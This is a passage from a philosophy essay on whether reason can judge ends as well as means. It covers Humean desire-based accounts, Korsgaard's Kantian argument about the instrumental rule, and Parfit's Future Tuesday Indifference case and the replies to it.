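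5. If it could lead from them to enlisting, the reason was internal all along, and if it couldn't, he has no such reason.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. A realist can say that Owen might come to see that a life of service was worth living without deriving this from any earlier desire, much as a student comes to see that a proof works. Williams thinks the realist must then explain how this could be a rational process. But his own account of deliberation is broad, since he says there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and "inspiration and conversion". If Owen could be converted to the army by imagining it vividly, and this counted as deliberation, we could not easily be sure that he had no internal reason to enlist.

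Williams isn't troubled by this vagueness, because he thinks only those who want to call Owen irrational need precision. The family can call Owen selfish or inconsiderate, but Williams calls their claim that he is irrational "bluff".

### What a better-informed self would want

Many Humeans go further than correcting particular mistakes and ask what a person would want if she knew everything relevant. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives two cases that motivate this. A woman is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they would make each other miserable. Someone else has never wanted pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Neither person's present desires are a good guide to what would benefit them.

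Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, which he described as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). As Velleman (1988) explains it, the person vividly and repeatedly pictures every piece of information whose content might change what she wants. No desire fails the test just because of what it is a desire for. If someone still wanted to count blades of grass afterward, Brandt would call the desire rational.

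However, a fully informed self might want the wrong things. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) considers a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. This self would like to spend the day on a hard mathematical problem, but we can infer very little from that about what would be good for the labourer.

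In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) avoids the problem by making the informed self an adviser. He imagines a person, A, becoming A+, who has complete knowledge of A's psychology and circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination and no faults in instrumental reasoning. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were going to return to A's actual position. The labourer's adviser might recommend a different job or an evening class rather than theorems. Rosati (1995) calls theories like this "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

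But it isn't clear why even an adviser's wishes should have authority over the person he advises. Vividly imagining every possible life might change someone so much that he no longer cared about what A cares about. The procedure could also destroy a desire without showing anything wrong with it. A man who repeatedly pictured the details of digestion might lose all interest in dining with his friends, but he wouldn't have discovered that the dinners weren't worth having. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) raises a related doubt about whether Railton can identify a person's good with natural facts and also explain why those facts have any normative force for her.

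David Enoch asks why Humeans should idealize at all. As Sobel reports his argument, people put new batteries in a watch because they want it to show the correct time, and the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, replacing the batteries would be pointless. Similarly, it makes sense to improve someone's information before consulting her desires if those desires are supposed to detect what is good for her, but not if her desires make things good for her.

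Sobel replies with an analogy to a taste test. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we might clean her palate between samples and make sure that she is equally hungry for each. We do this so that her preference responds to the ice cream rather than to the lingering taste of toothpaste, not because one flavour is best whatever she thinks of it. Similarly, information makes desires respond to what an option would really be like.

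Sobel's reply is a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies only as much idealizing as a person needs in order to know what she is choosing. It explains why Marta should listen to an adviser who shares her concerns and knows more about the post than she does. If learning all the facts would replace her concerns with different ones, the reply gives her much less reason to defer.

Fehige denies that this kind of replacement happens. He thinks that fully grasping a thing only reveals what someone wanted from the start. On his view, someone who would stop wanting a thing as soon as she looked at it more closely never wanted it. This is hard to believe about a woman who works for ten years to become a judge and loses interest once she sees what judges do all day. It seems more natural to say that she wanted to be a judge and then stopped than to say that she wanted some imaginary job.

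People might keep some desires that seem absurd even if they had more information, and Derek Parfit used desires that would persist in this way in his counterexamples to desire-based theories.

### What people cannot help caring about

If nothing supports Idris's attachment to his parents, it can look arbitrary, since no reason favours it over some other value. It can also look optional, as if he might drop it whenever it became inconvenient. Fehige's theory adds to the second worry, because he holds that people have reason to change their desires when this would bring them more fulfilment overall. Suppose a pill would make Idris indifferent to his parents and fascinated by tidal barrages. If the gain in fulfilment were large enough, Fehige would apparently have to recommend the pill, but Idris would probably be horrified by the suggestion.

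The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of love in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) can explain why. He describes love as a concern for the good of what one loves, for its own sake, which needn't be a response to any special merit. Parents' love for their children doesn't come from comparing them with other children and finding them better. Their love makes the children so important to them, and gives them reasons they wouldn't otherwise have. Idris cares about his parents, not about having as many satisfied desires as possible, so the pill offers him nothing in exchange for what he would lose.

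Frankfurt also holds that people can't simply decide what to love. He uses the term *volitional necessity* for cases in which a person can't bring herself to act against what she cares about and doesn't want to be able to. In one of his examples, a mother concludes that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, then finds that she can't go through with it. Her inability expresses her own love, and she doesn't endorse any desire to overcome it, whereas an addict who can't stop taking a drug may hate this about himself.

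If Idris is like this mother, his value isn't optional for him. Frankfurt adds that nobody can work out how to live without already caring about something, because if they cared about nothing, nothing would count for or against any answer. He concludes that people have to find out what they do care about before they can ask what they should care about.

The value may still be arbitrary. With a different childhood, Idris might have been just as unable to stop caring about something else. A man can be helplessly devoted to a cruel leader, and Frankfurt himself accepts that people can love thoroughly bad things. If being unable to stop caring gave a value its authority, a fanatic's values would have more authority than those of a thoughtful person who can imagine giving hers up.

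A Humean might add that the person must also endorse what he loves. But if the endorsement is only another desire, it needs support as much as the love does. If it is a judgment that the love is worth having, it presupposes the justification that Humeans say is unavailable. Frankfurt answers that a person can be *wholehearted*, meaning undivided in what he cares about. This would give him peace of mind, but he could still be devoted to the cruel leader.

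His account also leaves out many ordinary values. Marta might lose interest in new structures after a few dull years and not mind. It would be strange if that meant she had no reason to build anything now. Humeans would probably do better to follow Hubin and say that a value gives a person reasons for as long as she holds it, whether or not she could give it up. They can then admit that values are arbitrary in the sense that no reason favours them over their rivals. This is a defect only if such reasons are available, and the two sides disagree about whether they are.

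### The best action by the agent's own values

On the Humean view, an action is best for an agent if no other available action would better serve her final values, whether or not anything justifies those values. To apply this definition, we have to decide whether to use her actual desires or the ones she would have if fully informed. We also have to decide whether to judge actions by her beliefs, by the beliefs that would be reasonable for her, or by the facts.

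Suppose Marta thinks that the project has a 60% chance of success. She has ignored a good report that puts the chance at 5%. The report turns out to be wrong, and the project would in fact succeed, while the home office would stay open. Suppose also that if she fully understood what a life of building new things was like, she would care about it much less, and would give the permanent post a utility of 20 instead of 100. If her other utilities stay the same, the results are as follows, with the score for going first:

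| Probabilities based on | Actual desires | Informed desires |
|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs | Go (72 to 36) | Stay (24 to 36) |
| Reasonable beliefs | Stay (33.5 to 36) | Stay (29.5 to 36) |
| The facts | Go (100 to 40) | Stay (20 to 40) |

Hubin thinks the choice among beliefs, reasonable beliefs and facts depends on what we want to know. Marta would be making a purely practical mistake if she stayed while believing that going would serve her values better, and a mistake about the evidence if she went because she had ignored the report. Someone advising her, though, is trying to tell her what would actually serve her values, so the facts matter. Fehige, by contrast, defines the rational action by the agent's beliefs. On his definition, the man with the petrol acts rationally if he drinks it. Williams can agree while denying that the man has any reason to drink it.

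Marta can't consult the facts directly, so when she chooses she has to rely on her beliefs and try to make them reasonable. Deciding between actual and informed desires is harder. Using her actual desires fits the idea that her values don't have to pass a test before they count, but it could also imply that Sobel's woman should marry her sweetheart. Using informed desires avoids this, but critics often complain, as Sobel acknowledges, that nobody could know much about what a fully informed self would want.

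Hubin's own standard starts from a person's actual final values and corrects only her beliefs about what would serve them. It can imply that the woman should not marry, provided that what she wants for its own sake is a happy marriage and not this particular man. It also implies that Marta has reason to take the post, even though she would care much less about the work if she understood it better.

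## The Kantian reply: means-end reasoning needs ends one has reason to hold

Humeans who say that going is best for Marta rely on the rule that everyone, whatever they value, should take suitable means to their ends. But if reasoning can't establish what people should value, it isn't obvious how it can establish that they should act on what they value. Most modern Humeans think it can, but Kantians argue that Humeans aren't entitled to that claim.

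Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that reason can require people to take the means to their ends only if it also requires them to hold some ends. If she is right, it is incoherent to accept the instrumental rule as the only rule of practical reason.

### Korsgaard's argument

Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, discusses Korsgaard's example of a woman who has resolved to overcome her fear of roller coasters by riding one. When her turn comes, she is terrified and walks away. Most people would say she failed to do what she set out to do. But if a person's end is simply whatever she is pursuing at the time, the woman's end is now escape. Walking away is an excellent means to that end, so she would have made no mistake.

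The general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rule can guide people only if they could break it.
2. So if there is a rule that people must take the means to their ends, someone must be able to have an end and not take the means.
3. If a person's end is simply whatever she pursues, nobody could do this. Once she stops taking the means, she is no longer pursuing the end, so it is no longer her end.
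4. So a person must be able to have an end that she isn't pursuing.
5. She can have such an end only if she takes herself to have reason to pursue it, even when she feels more like doing something else. (Humeans deny this step.)
6. She can take herself to have such a reason only if she accepts some principle about which ends to adopt.
7. So the rule about means cannot be the only rule of practical reason.

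Humeans can accept the argument as far as the fourth step. Hubin gave up revealed preference for much the same reason. Humeans can also explain how someone fails to pursue an end she still has, and their explanation need not mention reasons for the end.

Sinhababu (2011) offers such an explanation in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*. Korsgaard had objected that Humeans make irrational action impossible, because they hold that people always maximize their expected desire-satisfaction and that doing so is rational. Sinhababu answers that a desire's momentary force can differ from its strength as a standing disposition. People act on the momentary force of their desires, but the standing strength determines what it is rational for them to do. The sight of the track might give the woman's fear far more force than it usually has. She would then be acting irrationally by the standard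 of her own desires, whether or not overcoming the fear was worth doing.

Korsgaard could ask why the standing desires should have authority over the fear, and Sinhababu's distinction doesn't settle that. But her fifth step, a claim about what it takes to have an end at all, seems too strong. Someone can be set on finishing a crossword, admit that there is no reason to care about it, and still be annoyed with herself for giving up.

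Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, discusses cleverness, his term for the skill people can show in pursuing ends they believe to be bad. A man who has decided to ruin a colleague, and despises himself for it, still bungles his own plan if he forgets to post the anonymous letter. This is hard to explain if choosing an end means endorsing it as good.

In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) points out that "you ought to exercise" applies only to people who have some end that exercise serves, such as health. But the general rule that people must take the means to the ends they will applies to all rational beings, whatever they want. So Humeans who accept this rule already accept one requirement that doesn't depend on desire. Finlay explains that rationalists use this against Humeans, because someone who accepts one such requirement seems to have no principled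 reason to rule out others.

Korsgaard derives the rule of means-end reasoning from what willing is. To will an end is to set oneself to cause it, and means are the causes available to a person. She thinks the moral law also comes from what willing is. Causes operate according to laws, so a will must have a law as well. A free will can't take its law from anything outside itself, so it can only follow principles that are fit to be laws for every rational being.

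This last move is the hardest to accept. A will may need some settled principle to be more than a series of impulses, but a card sharp who always cheats strangers and never friends has one, and he doesn't want everyone else to adopt it. Korsgaard would say that he took it from his inclinations and so isn't acting freely. She then has to show that people can't freely adopt a principle because it suits what they care about, which Humeans think everyone does.

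Her view also has trouble with the requirement that people be able to break a rule. As Pauer-Studer (2017) explains in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, if following the moral law is part of what it is to act, then a person who breaks it doesn't seem to be acting at all. Korsgaard answers that an attempt at willing can fall short of the standards that define willing and still be an attempt. This may be right, but Humeans can say the same about ends. If a defective act of will is still an act of will, the woman at the roller coaster can pursue her end defectively and still have it.

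### A man who intends a murder

Suppose a man intends to poison his uncle and believes he will succeed only if he intends to buy arsenic. According to the *narrow-scope* version of the instrumental rule, if someone intends an end and believes he will achieve it only if he intends a certain means, he ought to intend the means. The man meets both conditions, so under this rule he ought to intend to buy arsenic.

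A person can't give himself a reason to buy arsenic merely by deciding to kill someone. Philosophers call this problem *bootstrapping*. Way's example of a student who can pass a class only by cheating raises it too.

The usual answer is to apply "ought" to the whole conditional, which makes the rule *wide-scope*. The two versions are:

$$\text{Narrow:}\quad I(e) \wedge B(m,e) \;\rightarrow\; O[\,I(m)\,]$$

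$$\text{Wide:}\quad O[\,I(e) \wedge B(m,e) \;\rightarrow\; I(m)\,]$$

Here *I(e)* means that the person intends the end *e*, and *B(m,e)* means that he believes he will achieve *e* only if he intends the means *m*. *O* means that whatever is in the brackets ought to be so.

The poisoner breaks the wide-scope rule if he intends the murder, believes that he must intend to buy arsenic, and doesn't intend to buy any. He can comply either by intending to buy it or by giving up the murder. So we can't conclude that he ought to intend to buy arsenic, or that the student ought to cheat.

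The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the belief has to be about *intending* the means. A dentist intends to pull a tooth and believes that she can't do it without causing pain. She isn't incoherent if she doesn't intend to cause the pain, because she can expect to remove the tooth without that intention. But she won't remove the tooth unless she intends to use her instruments.

The poisoner can also comply with the wide-scope rule in a third way, by convincing himself that flour would work as well as arsenic. Finlay credits this option to Mark Schroeder and ignores it because nobody thinks it rational. Defenders of the rule can exclude it by adding that beliefs should follow the evidence. But Humeans have no similar rule about final ends that would require him to give up the murder rather than buy the arsenic.

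The wide-scope rule also doesn't prevent *desires* from giving the man a reason. On the Humean view, if his uncle's death would serve what he cares about, he has some reason to buy arsenic even before he forms any intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related example, in which someone has reason to improve a college's policy but can do so only by killing an old don who blocks every change. Many people would deny that this gives anyone a reason to kill the don. Some philosophers reply that the reason exists but is so heavily outweighed by others that nobody would bother to mention it. Humeans can say this about a poisoner who is fond of his uncle or afraid of prison, but not about one who cares about nothing that the murder would damage.

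Korsgaard's view avoids this difficulty. She holds that a person has reason to take the means only if he has reason to will the end, and that the means and the end must both be at least morally permissible. The poisoner therefore has no reason to buy arsenic. On her view, someone with a duty to stay healthy would also have reason to exercise, even if she didn't care about her health.

| View | Does the man have a reason to buy the arsenic? | What is wrong if he intends the murder but not the purchase? |
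|---|---|---|
| Narrow-scope rule | Yes, because he intends the murder | He doesn't intend the means |
| Wide-scope rule | His intention doesn't give him one | His attitudes don't fit together, and he could fix this by giving up the murder |
| Desire-based reasons | Yes, if the death would serve what he cares about | He is failing to serve what he cares about |
| Korsgaard | No, because the murder is impermissible | He shouldn't will the murder at all |

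Most people would probably prefer Korsgaard's answer about the arsenic. But the wide-scope rule also weakens her case against the Humeans, because it concerns a combination of attitudes and so doesn't seem to require that any end be worth having. Similarly, if a woman believes that today is Sunday, that the bank never opens on Sundays, and that the bank is open today, we can call her inconsistent without identifying anything she is required to believe.

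Korsgaard could reply that consistency matters among beliefs because inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, but that it's less clear why intentions should fit together if no end is better than any other. Humeans can answer that a person who intends an end but won't intend the means she believes necessary will fail to achieve that end if her belief is true. This gives her a reason to care about coherence as long as she wants the end, whether or not it is worth wanting.

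### Carroll's tortoise

James Dreier uses a puzzle from Lewis Carroll to show why Humeans can't explain the instrumental rule by saying that people ought to take the means to their ends because they have a further desire to be instrumentally rational. His essay appeared in the same 1997 collection as Korsgaard's.

In Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts it but still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs another premise to connect all of these with the conclusion, and so on forever. The tortoise lacks the disposition to draw conclusions from premises, and no additional premise can give it to him.

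Suppose that Nora wants to pass an exam and knows that she will pass only if she studies. Nothing else competes for her time, but she doesn't study, because she sees no connection between wanting to pass and doing what it takes. Giving her a desire to be instrumentally rational wouldn't help. Studying would then be a means to two of her ends, but she ignores the means to her ends, so she still wouldn't study.

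By contrast, a man who never thinks about his future will start saving money if he acquires a desire to be prudent, because he already takes the means to his ends. A desire to be generous would work in the same way. So would a desire to obey the moral law, although Kantians would say that he was then obeying it for the wrong reason. In each case, a new desire can make up for indifference to the requirement, but it can't for Nora.

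Dreier concludes that the instrumental rule has a special status, because people couldn't have reasons to act at all without it. Humeans can use this to answer the rationalists, since it lets them accept this one requirement and remain sceptical about the rest without being arbitrary. But they have to give up the claim that every practical requirement gets its authority from a desire.

The puzzle shows that Nora lacks a disposition that no further desire can replace, but it doesn't establish that she is breaking a norm. If she ignored the means to everything, and didn't even reach for a glass when she was thirsty, we might doubt that she wanted anything. Taking means may be part of having ends, rather than a requirement of reason that applies once people have them.

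### Giving up the instrumental rule too

Finlay defends a version of this idea. He agrees with Hume that reason commands nothing, not even that we take the means to our ends. For something to be a command of reason, he thinks, people must be able to break it, and nobody could sensibly object that it demands too much. He argues that every version of the instrumental rule fails one of these tests.

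A rule about desires requires too much. Finlay imagines valuing world peace while believing that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. It would be unreasonable to require someone in this position either to start killing people or to stop valuing peace. So the rule must be about intentions, and it must allow people to give up the end. This leads Finlay to the wide-scope version, which he finds perfectly reasonable but thinks nobody can break.

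Finlay's argument depends on what intentions are. He says that intending an end is intending to do whatever is necessary to bring it about, and that intending something is having one's planning track it. For example, suppose a man wants to spot a kitten on the floor of a dark room so that he doesn't step on it. He believes that he must turn on the light, and that doing so will startle the fish. If the switch didn't work, he would look for another way to light the room, but not for another way to startle the fish. So he intends to turn on the light and doesn't intend to startle the fish. Finlay concludes that as long as the man intends to spot the kitten and thinks he must turn on the light to do it, his planning will track turning on the light, so he intends it.

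People who seem to break the rule must therefore not be breaking it. A smoker who has resolved to quit can smoke one more cigarette without giving up any necessary means, since he could still quit tomorrow. But if he had resolved never to smoke again from this moment, Finlay can't imagine him lighting up while still intending that. He may wish he had kept to the plan, but he has abandoned it. Similarly, the woman who walks away from the roller coaster no longer intends to ride it.

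Korsgaard answers that willing an end commits a person over time, and that someone who always lets difficulty or boredom stop her never really wills anything. Finlay replies that even if he had resolved as a child never to make his own children eat vegetables, and had never consciously dropped the resolution, it wouldn't be irrational for him to make his daughter eat hers.

This is a good reply to the idea that resolutions bind people until they cancel them. It's less convincing about a smoker who made his resolution an hour ago and will reproach himself in five minutes. Finlay's account of intention also seems too tidy. People sometimes fail to draw the obvious conclusion from two of their beliefs, and we don't usually say they have stopped believing one of them. Similarly, a student might intend to graduate, know that she must submit a form by Friday to graduate, think about both during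 the week, and never form the intention to submit it. Finlay would have to say she lost sight of the deadline or gave up on graduating, but his theory seems to be the only reason to insist on this.

Finlay's argument also covers only the means that a person thinks are necessary. He allows that it may be irrational to choose a worse means over a better one for no good reason, though he thinks he could extend his argument to this case. The exception matters because questions about the best action are usually about better and worse options. Marta's table compares 72 with 36. If she stayed while believing that going would serve her values better, Finlay's argument about necessary means would not show that her values had changed.

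In *Practical Nihilism*, Millgram (2023) gives a very different argument for dropping the rule. Millgram holds that people are so bad at working out what to do that they don't know what doing it well would look like. Doctors spent centuries giving treatments that didn't work, and Millgram suspects that they didn't care enough about effectiveness to check. Much more recently, when two careful studies found that injecting cement into fractured spines worked no better than a placebo, some surgeons insisted that they had seen it relieve pain in one patient after another. Millgram says that successes and failures are harder to count in most other areas of life, so people have even less right to be confident there.

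Millgram also uses nihilism to find a gap in Korsgaard's reasoning. On his reading of her earlier essay "Skepticism about Practical Reason", any argument for moving from nihilism to the instrumental rule would also support stronger requirements, and any objection to those requirements would also count against the instrumental rule. This would show that nobody can accept the instrumental rule alone, but not whether to accept the stronger requirements or return to nihilism. Korsgaard accepts the stronger requirements because she thinks nihilism isn't a practical option. If it is one, Millgram says, her argument is incomplete.

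Millgram is right about the logic, but his evidence is mostly about how well people reason about means and ends. The surgeons believed that the cement worked, so they were wrong about what would relieve pain, but they weren't intending an end while refusing the means. We can call the treatment a failure only by asking whether it served its end. Millgram acknowledges that parts of his argument depend on our competence with means-end reasoning, so the argument can't easily support the conclusion that there is no such thing.

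### Other explanations of the same fault

A less drastic option is to accept that instrumental incoherence is a fault but explain it by some other rule. According to *cognitivists*, among whom Sylvan counts Wallace, the fault is in a person's beliefs. In a simple version of the theory, anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. Suppose Marta intends to take the post, so she believes that she will. She also believes that she will take it only if she intends to apply for a visa, and she knows that she doesn't intend to apply. These beliefs can't all be true, and we can show this without any principle about which ends to adopt.

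The simple version doesn't fit every case. A smoker can intend to quit while doubting he will succeed. People can also be wrong about what they intend. If Marta falsely believed she intended to apply for the visa, her beliefs would be consistent, but her intentions still wouldn't fit together.

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan argues that we can do without instrumental rationality altogether, rather than reducing the fault to inconsistent beliefs or a violation of the moral law. Sylvan reserves the word "instrumental" for reasoning such as that of someone who intends to bring about peace, believes that disarmament would help, and so decides to pursue disarmament for the sake of peace. A lot of practical reasoning doesn't work this way. Someone who wants to respect a housemate's privacy will knock before entering her room. Knocking is what respecting her privacy amounts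 to in that situation, not a means of producing respect. Similarly, a person can treasure a scarf as a token of friendship without using it to achieve anything.

Sylvan thinks the same pattern explains cases that philosophers usually treat as instrumental. An intention is rational when it expresses a way of valuing something, so rationality depends on people acting *for the sake of* their values rather than *in order to* produce results.

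This description fits Idris's Sunday lunches well, because they are part of being close to his parents. It fits Marta less well when she chooses a concrete that won't crack in seawater. Sylvan can say she chooses it for the sake of the barrage. But suppose she valued the barrage, knew which concrete would last, and ordered a different one for no reason. If Sylvan says she isn't valuing the barrage properly, then valuing it properly includes taking the means to keep it standing, which is very close to the instrumental rule.

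Humeans could accept either of these accounts. Cognitivists appeal to rules about belief, and Sylvan appeals to what the agent values, whether or not it is worth valuing.

### Keeping only the instrumental rule

Humeans can therefore consistently hold that the wide-scope rule is the only requirement of practical reason. They have to treat ends as states of mind distinct from behaviour, and they can use Dreier's argument to explain why they accept this rule and not others. Korsgaard seems to be wrong that such a view is incoherent.

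But the wide-scope rule by itself gives Marta no reason to take the post. If she intends to build the barrage and believes that she must intend to move abroad to do it, she can comply either by intending to move or by giving up the barrage. She complies even if she gives it up just to avoid boring visa forms. She could abandon every project as soon as it bored her without breaking the rule.

Humeans can say that going is best for Marta, and that she has reason to go, only if they add that what she cares about gives her reasons. This thesis of desire-based reasons is a principle about which ends count, namely those the agent cares about, rather than a rule about means. So Korsgaard is right that Humeans can't get everything they want from the instrumental rule without some principle about ends.

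However, the principle Humeans need doesn't require anyone to adopt a particular end, and it doesn't exclude any end that someone might care about. People can still break it, as Marta would if she stayed home while caring more about the barrage. So Korsgaard's point that people must be able to break a rule gives Humeans no reason to adopt a stricter principle. The combined position looks stable, but if the poisoner wants his uncle dead for its own sake and has made no mistake about the facts, Humeans can't say that he has a reason to want anything else.

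## The realist reply: some ends are contrary to reason

Realists, unlike Humeans, can say that the death of the poisoner's uncle isn't worth wanting for its own sake, however much the poisoner wants it. On their view, wanting something doesn't create a reason to get it. People's reasons for acting come from their reasons to want some things and to avoid others. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit calls this an old-fashioned view. He says the opposite view, usually attributed to Hume, has come to dominate much of philosophy and economics, and that he sees no reason to accept it.

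### The man who ignores Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a desire irrational if its object is in no respect worth desiring, and even more irrational if the object is worth avoiding. He applies this test leniently. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and neither are making a mistake. Someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon, an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, may simply like the idea, and Parfit thinks it an excellent whim. He is less sure about people who feel an urge to jump at the edge of a precipice. Their desire makes sense if they would love to soar through the air, but it may be irrational if they see nothing good about jumping.

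Parfit finds clearer cases in preferences between future pains. Someone who chooses the worse of two pains might still have a reason, such as doing penance, training himself to endure pain, or hoping that suffering will make him wise. So Parfit describes a man who has no such reason. This man cares equally about his pleasures and pains in every part of his future except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone does, but he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. Parfit concludes, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

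This man passes decision theory's tests of coherence. We could assign a utility of 0 to the Tuesday operation and −5 to the Wednesday operation, and these numbers would represent his preferences on Monday. He also takes suitable means to his ends. If he is irrational, it must be because of what he prefers.

To answer the objection that the example is too bizarre to be worth discussing, Parfit compares it with a common attitude. Many people care more about pain this afternoon than about pain in a few weeks, and sometimes they postpone an ordeal even though waiting will make it worse. Parfit imagines a man with a cruder version of this bias, who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because at half weight the three weeks count as only a week and a half. Another imaginary man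 gives generously when a fire or flood hits people within a mile of his home, but won't help people a mile and a quarter away. Parfit thinks both men are irrational because they draw arbitrary lines. The first man, for example, cares half as much about a pain in 53 weeks as about one in 52, though it would be just as painful.

Parfit also says that someone who cares about nobody else is deplorable but may not be irrational. So the generous man with the one-mile limit can be accused of irrationality when a completely selfish man perhaps cannot. Humeans could reply that if the fault is arbitrariness, a rule of coherence might explain it. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell describes such a rule, which requires people to treat like cases alike. The rule applies to combinations of desires, so a Humean could accept it and still hold that any single desire would be rational if combined with the right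 others.

But nobody can apply the rule without knowing which cases are alike. The man can point out that his cases do differ, since some pains fall on a Tuesday and others don't. Idris treats his own parents differently from the couple next door, and few people would call that arbitrary. To explain why only the man's distinction is arbitrary, a Humean seems to have to judge that being someone's parent matters and falling on a Tuesday doesn't. She could instead say that the man's own concern about how experiences feel commits him to ignoring dates, but he could reply that he never cared how experiences on future Tuesdays would feel.

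### Street's reply and a third version of the man

Sharon Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) defends the man. Her argument depends on what happens to his preferences when Tuesday arrives. Chappell sets out the argument and objects to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

In one version, the man's preferences flip at midnight. On Monday he is happy to schedule agony for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would do anything to cancel it. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are in conflict, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. The earlier self may therefore be wronging the Tuesday self, and we might be reacting to that cruelty rather than to a failure of reason.

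In the other version, the man, whom Chappell calls Indy, has the same preferences every day, including Tuesdays. When Indy is in pain on a Tuesday, he remains calm, rather like a Buddhist monk who has learned to distance himself from the pain of hot coals. Street holds that once we imagine Indy in detail, he seems strange but not mistaken.

Parfit's description fits the first version, since his man minds pain on Tuesdays while it is happening. Defending Indy therefore doesn't yet defend Parfit's man. Chappell adds that Indy isn't a good test of indifference to Tuesdays either. If pain doesn't make Indy suffer on Tuesdays, he avoids suffering by choosing Tuesday, as any sensible hedonist would. Even in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding the pain. His preference may depend on how the pain affects him rather than on the date.

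Chappell proposes a third version in which the man's psychology has no weekly cycle and he disregards Tuesdays as such. If he mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain would be as agonizing for him as on any other day. Chappell then has him choose whether a machine will make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, after convincing him that it is Wednesday, or moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he accepts worse suffering because of the day it falls on, and Chappell thinks he then seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

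This version is awkward for Humeans. While the machine is running, the man is desperate for the pain to stop, but only because he is wrong about what day it is. Humeans who adjust people's desires to correct for false beliefs would have to tell him that this is his only mistake. Street could accept even this, because the case doesn't reveal any contradiction in what the man wants. Chappell's conclusion depends on the intuition that the man is still irrational.

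That intuition is good evidence against the claim that a person is rational as long as he is coherent and well informed, but it is less clear what explains the intuition. People may call the man irrational partly because they can't imagine being like him. Even if they are right, he might be breaking a rule against arbitrary distinctions rather than ignoring a reason that agony gives everyone. The choice between agony and mild pain is also about as easy as a choice could be, so being sure about it doesn't help us much with Idris, who has to choose between his parents and a career.

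### Future agony

Suppose the man stops being arbitrary by becoming indifferent to future agony on every day of the week. He now treats like cases alike, but Chappell argues that he has only become more consistently irrational. Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony, and to try to avoid it. The argument that Chappell builds on this claim runs roughly as follows:

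1. Everyone has reason to want to avoid future agony and to try to avoid it, whatever they now want.
2. On the Humean view, a person has reason to avoid future agony only if this would serve something she now cares about.
3. Someone could know all the facts and still care about nothing that avoiding future agony would serve.
4. The Humean view implies that she has no reason to avoid it.
5. So the Humean view is false.

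A masochist might have good reason to accept some pain because it will bring him pleasure. Chappell excludes such cases by using "agony" for a state that the person experiences as entirely bad.

According to Chappell, Sobel replies that Humeans can give up the second premise. When the agony comes, the person will want it to stop, so she will have a reason to avoid it then. Sobel suggests that if someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. So she should avoid the agony even though she doesn't yet care about it.

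This gives the right answer about what to do, but not every Humean can accept it. Williams couldn't, because nothing this woman now cares about would lead her to avoid the agony. Sobel's principle is also a problem when people expect to want things that conflict with their present values, a case Parfit discussed.

Chappell thinks Sobel's reply leaves out half of the first premise. Under that reply, the woman has a reason to *avoid* future agony but not a reason to *want* to avoid it, since Humeans take final wants as given. A Humean might answer that nobody needs such a reason, because wanting agony to stop is part of being in agony. That answer works for present agony, but the argument is about future agony.

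Sobel's principle also treats her future desire to escape agony like any other desire of the same strength. It implies that if she were later going to want just as strongly to count blades of grass, or to be in agony without enjoying it, these desires would give her equally strong reasons now. Most people would say the desire to escape agony is warranted and the other two aren't.

A Humean could deny that everyone has reason to avoid future agony. She could still call the indifferent woman reckless and try to protect her, much as Hubin would urge Nazis to act against their own values. This position is consistent but hard to believe. J. L. Mackie thought realism was even harder to believe, because values that give people reasons to act regardless of their desires would be too "queer" to be part of the universe. Parfit replies in the Cogito interview that ordinary reasons for caring about things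 don't seem queer at all. He adds that if there couldn't be such reasons, there couldn't be reasons for believing anything either, and we might as well give up philosophy and science.

The comparison with belief answers the complaint that no fact could count in favour of an attitude. But evidence supports a belief by making it more likely to be true, and desires aren't true or false. Realists need something else that makes a desire correct. With agony, they can convincingly point to how it feels. It is much harder to say what would show that building a new kind of barrage is worth wanting.

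### What realists mean by the best action

On the realist view, an action is best if no other available action has stronger support from reasons that don't depend on the agent's values. For the man choosing between operations, this standard and the Humean one give opposite answers. Suppose the Tuesday operation would cause 90 units of pain and the Wednesday operation 5:

| Operation | Score by his own values on Monday | Score by how much it will hurt |
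|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0 | −90 |
| Wednesday | −5 | −5 |

The Tuesday operation is best by his own values, but the Wednesday operation is best by the realist's standard. Correcting his desires to account for missing information wouldn't remove the disagreement, because he already knows all the facts about both operations.

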